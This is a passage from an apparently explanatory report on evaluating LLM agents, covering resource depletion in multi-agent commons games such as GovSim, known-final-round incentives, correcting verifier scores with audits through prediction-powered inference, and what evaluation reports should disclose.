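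Two variations give evidence about the other causes. Prompting each agent to predict what the others would do raised survival only to 32.2%. Yuan and colleagues think that expecting the others to harvest gave each agent a reason to harvest first, which is a failure of coordination. They also removed from the successful prompt the step in which agents check whether they are all drawing on the same resource. Survival fell to 58.1% because the agents still coordinated, but they shared out the whole pool instead of only the part that would grow back.

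Other games also suggest that depletion depends on more than a model's attitude to the future. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four agents with equal power kept a shared fund near its maximum for 12 rounds, while groups with unequal power exhausted it earlier and more often. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) falsely told agents that using green energy would restore a shared environment. The agents depleted it less when they could see its current level. An agent that believes a resource is recovering may overuse it even if it cares a great deal about the future.

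An evaluator who finds that a group has drained a resource can narrow down the cause in three steps:

1. Put one agent in charge of the whole resource. If it preserves the resource, the group probably failed to coordinate.
2. If the single agent also drains it, show the agent how much each choice would leave in every later round. If it now preserves the resource, the earlier failure was probably one of calculation.
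3. If it still drains the resource, check whether its instructions gave it a reason to care about later rounds. If they did, it is probably giving those rounds too little weight.

More reasoning can serve as a rough version of the second step. In the scarcest energy condition, it reduced Gemini's average gap from 0.455 to 0.102, which suggests that poor calculation explained much of Gemini's depletion. It made no significant difference for the other two models.

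Evaluations should score how much a group harvests as well as how long the resource lasts, since a group that harvests nothing will preserve the resource indefinitely. In GovSim's pasture scenario, groups using Yuan and colleagues' prompt lasted 72.0% of the rounds, compared with 49.7% for groups using one rival prompt, but both harvested almost the same amount (254 and 257 units, respectively).

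### When everyone knows the last round

Results are harder to interpret when the agents know which round is the last. In the 20-round game in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), as in the ten-year fishery, the group earns most by taking everything in the last round. In GovSim, a group that conserves the pool until the last round and then takes all of it earns 11 × 50 + 100 = 650 units, compared with 600 for a group that takes 50 every round. An evaluator who looked only at the final stock would fail the group that had managed the resource best by the rules of the game.

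The known end can also cause trouble much earlier. Suppose it is round 11 of 12, the pool is full, and the other four agents each take 10 units. A selfish agent that also takes 10 can expect an equal share of the full pool in the last round, when everyone takes what they can, for a total of 10 + 20 = 30 units. If it instead takes all 60 units that the others leave in round 11, it gets twice as much. Since all five agents can work this out, none can rely on the others in round 11, and the same argument then applies to round 10 and every round before it. Selfish agents might therefore drain the pool in the first round because they thought carefully about the future.

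If the agents don't know when the game will end, the argument has no last round to start from. An agent that expects more than six rounds, including the current one, gains more by taking 10 units each round than by taking 60 at once, as long as the others also hold back.

Making the game longer helps in a different way, because the final round then hardly affects the total harvest and small mistakes have more rounds to accumulate. Yuan and colleagues also ran GovSim for 120 rounds, with agents who knew when the game would end. Emptying the pool at the end adds 50 units to a total of 6,000, a gain of less than 1%, compared with 8% over 12 rounds. Each agent still has an incentive to take everything before the others do. An evaluator can hide when the game ends, or report the stock several rounds before the end as well as at the end. Otherwise, an empty pool after the last round is weak evidence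 of short-sightedness.

### Combining many cheap scores with a few audits

Long tests and expert reviews are expensive, so evaluators often have thousands of automatic scores and only a few trustworthy ones. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes an overall estimate from the automatic scores and corrects it with the trustworthy ones.

Suppose a verifier passes 80% of a coding agent's 10,000 runs. Maintainers audit 200 of the runs, chosen at random. They find that 40 are false passes and 4 are false fails, which is 20% and 2% of all the audited runs. (The error rates in the section on checking by program were shares of the wrong and the right attempts, so the two kinds of figure are not interchangeable.) Then

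corrected rate = pass rate − false passes + false fails = 0.80 − 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.62.

The maintainers could have estimated the success rate from their 200 audits alone. The verifier's scores help because they show whether the audited runs happened to be unusual. If the verifier had passed 84% of the audited runs instead of 80%, and made the same numbers of errors, the estimate from the audits alone would have been 66%. The corrected estimate would still be 62%, because it uses the pass rate from all 10,000 runs.

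The size of the benefit depends on how often the verifier and the maintainers disagree. The difference between their verdicts is −1 for a false pass, +1 for a false fail and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.22 − 0.18² = 0.1876. The standard error of the corrected rate is about

√(0.1876/200 + 0.80 × 0.20/10,000) ≈ 0.031,

or 3.1 percentage points. For the audits alone it is

√(0.62 × 0.38/200) ≈ 0.034,

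or 3.4 points. The maintainers could have achieved the same improvement with about 47 more audits and no verifier. A refinement of the method gives a poor verifier less weight, but even the best weight would reduce the standard error only to 2.9 points.

Adding more automatic scores would hardly reduce the uncertainty, because almost all of it comes from the 200 audits. If a better verifier gave false passes on only 3% of runs and false fails on 2%, the standard error would drop to 1.7 points. The maintainers would need about 860 audits to get the same precision without the verifier.

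*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. Suppose a model and its judge are each right 90% of the time, and the judge errs only by marking correct answers wrong. Even with unlimited scores from that judge, 200 audits would give an estimate only as precise as 360 audits would without it.

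This limit matters most for the strongest models, since there may be no better model to judge them. It doesn't apply to every automatic check. A test suite can be more accurate than the agent because it runs the code, and the verifier in the main example is right on 78% of runs while the agent succeeds on 62%. But that verifier still saved little, so a verifier needs more than higher accuracy than the agent to be useful.

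The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If the 10,000 runs consist of 100 attempts at each of 100 tasks, the results depend heavily on which tasks the developer chose, and the uncertainty about performance on new tasks is larger than the formula gives. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had a similar problem, since their more than 17,000 agent-rounds came from only 180 runs. They therefore treated each run as one observation.

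Finally, the correction to the verifier depends on how accurately the auditors judge the runs. The maintainers in METR's study often rejected human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. If the auditors here were equally strict, the corrected rate of 62% could be well below the share of runs that the projects would have accepted, and the standard error would not reflect this error.

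### What a report should state

A reader can judge an evaluation of a latent objective only if its authors disclose how they chose and tested the measure. For the coding agent above, they should state at least the following:

- The objective, in words specific enough for someone to disagree with. "A developer new to the project can add a payment method without editing unrelated files" is more useful than "high-quality code".
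- The proxy, and how they used it. They should list the measures that supplied the reward, those that helped them choose between versions of the agent, and those that they used only once, at the end.
- The horizon. This includes the number of rounds, whether the agent knew when they would end, and how long the real consequences would take to appear. Eight rounds of additions to a small program are weak evidence about two years of maintenance by a team.
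- The audit size, together with how they selected the runs, how many different tasks the runs covered and how often two auditors agreed. With 200 audits, the authors should report the result as 62%, with a 95% interval of about 56 to 68%.
- The failures that the test could not have shown. If only agents extended the code, the test could not show whether people would understand it. Rare failures belong here too. A fault that affects one run in 1,000 has an 82% chance of being absent from a random sample of 200, so a clean audit would say very little about it.
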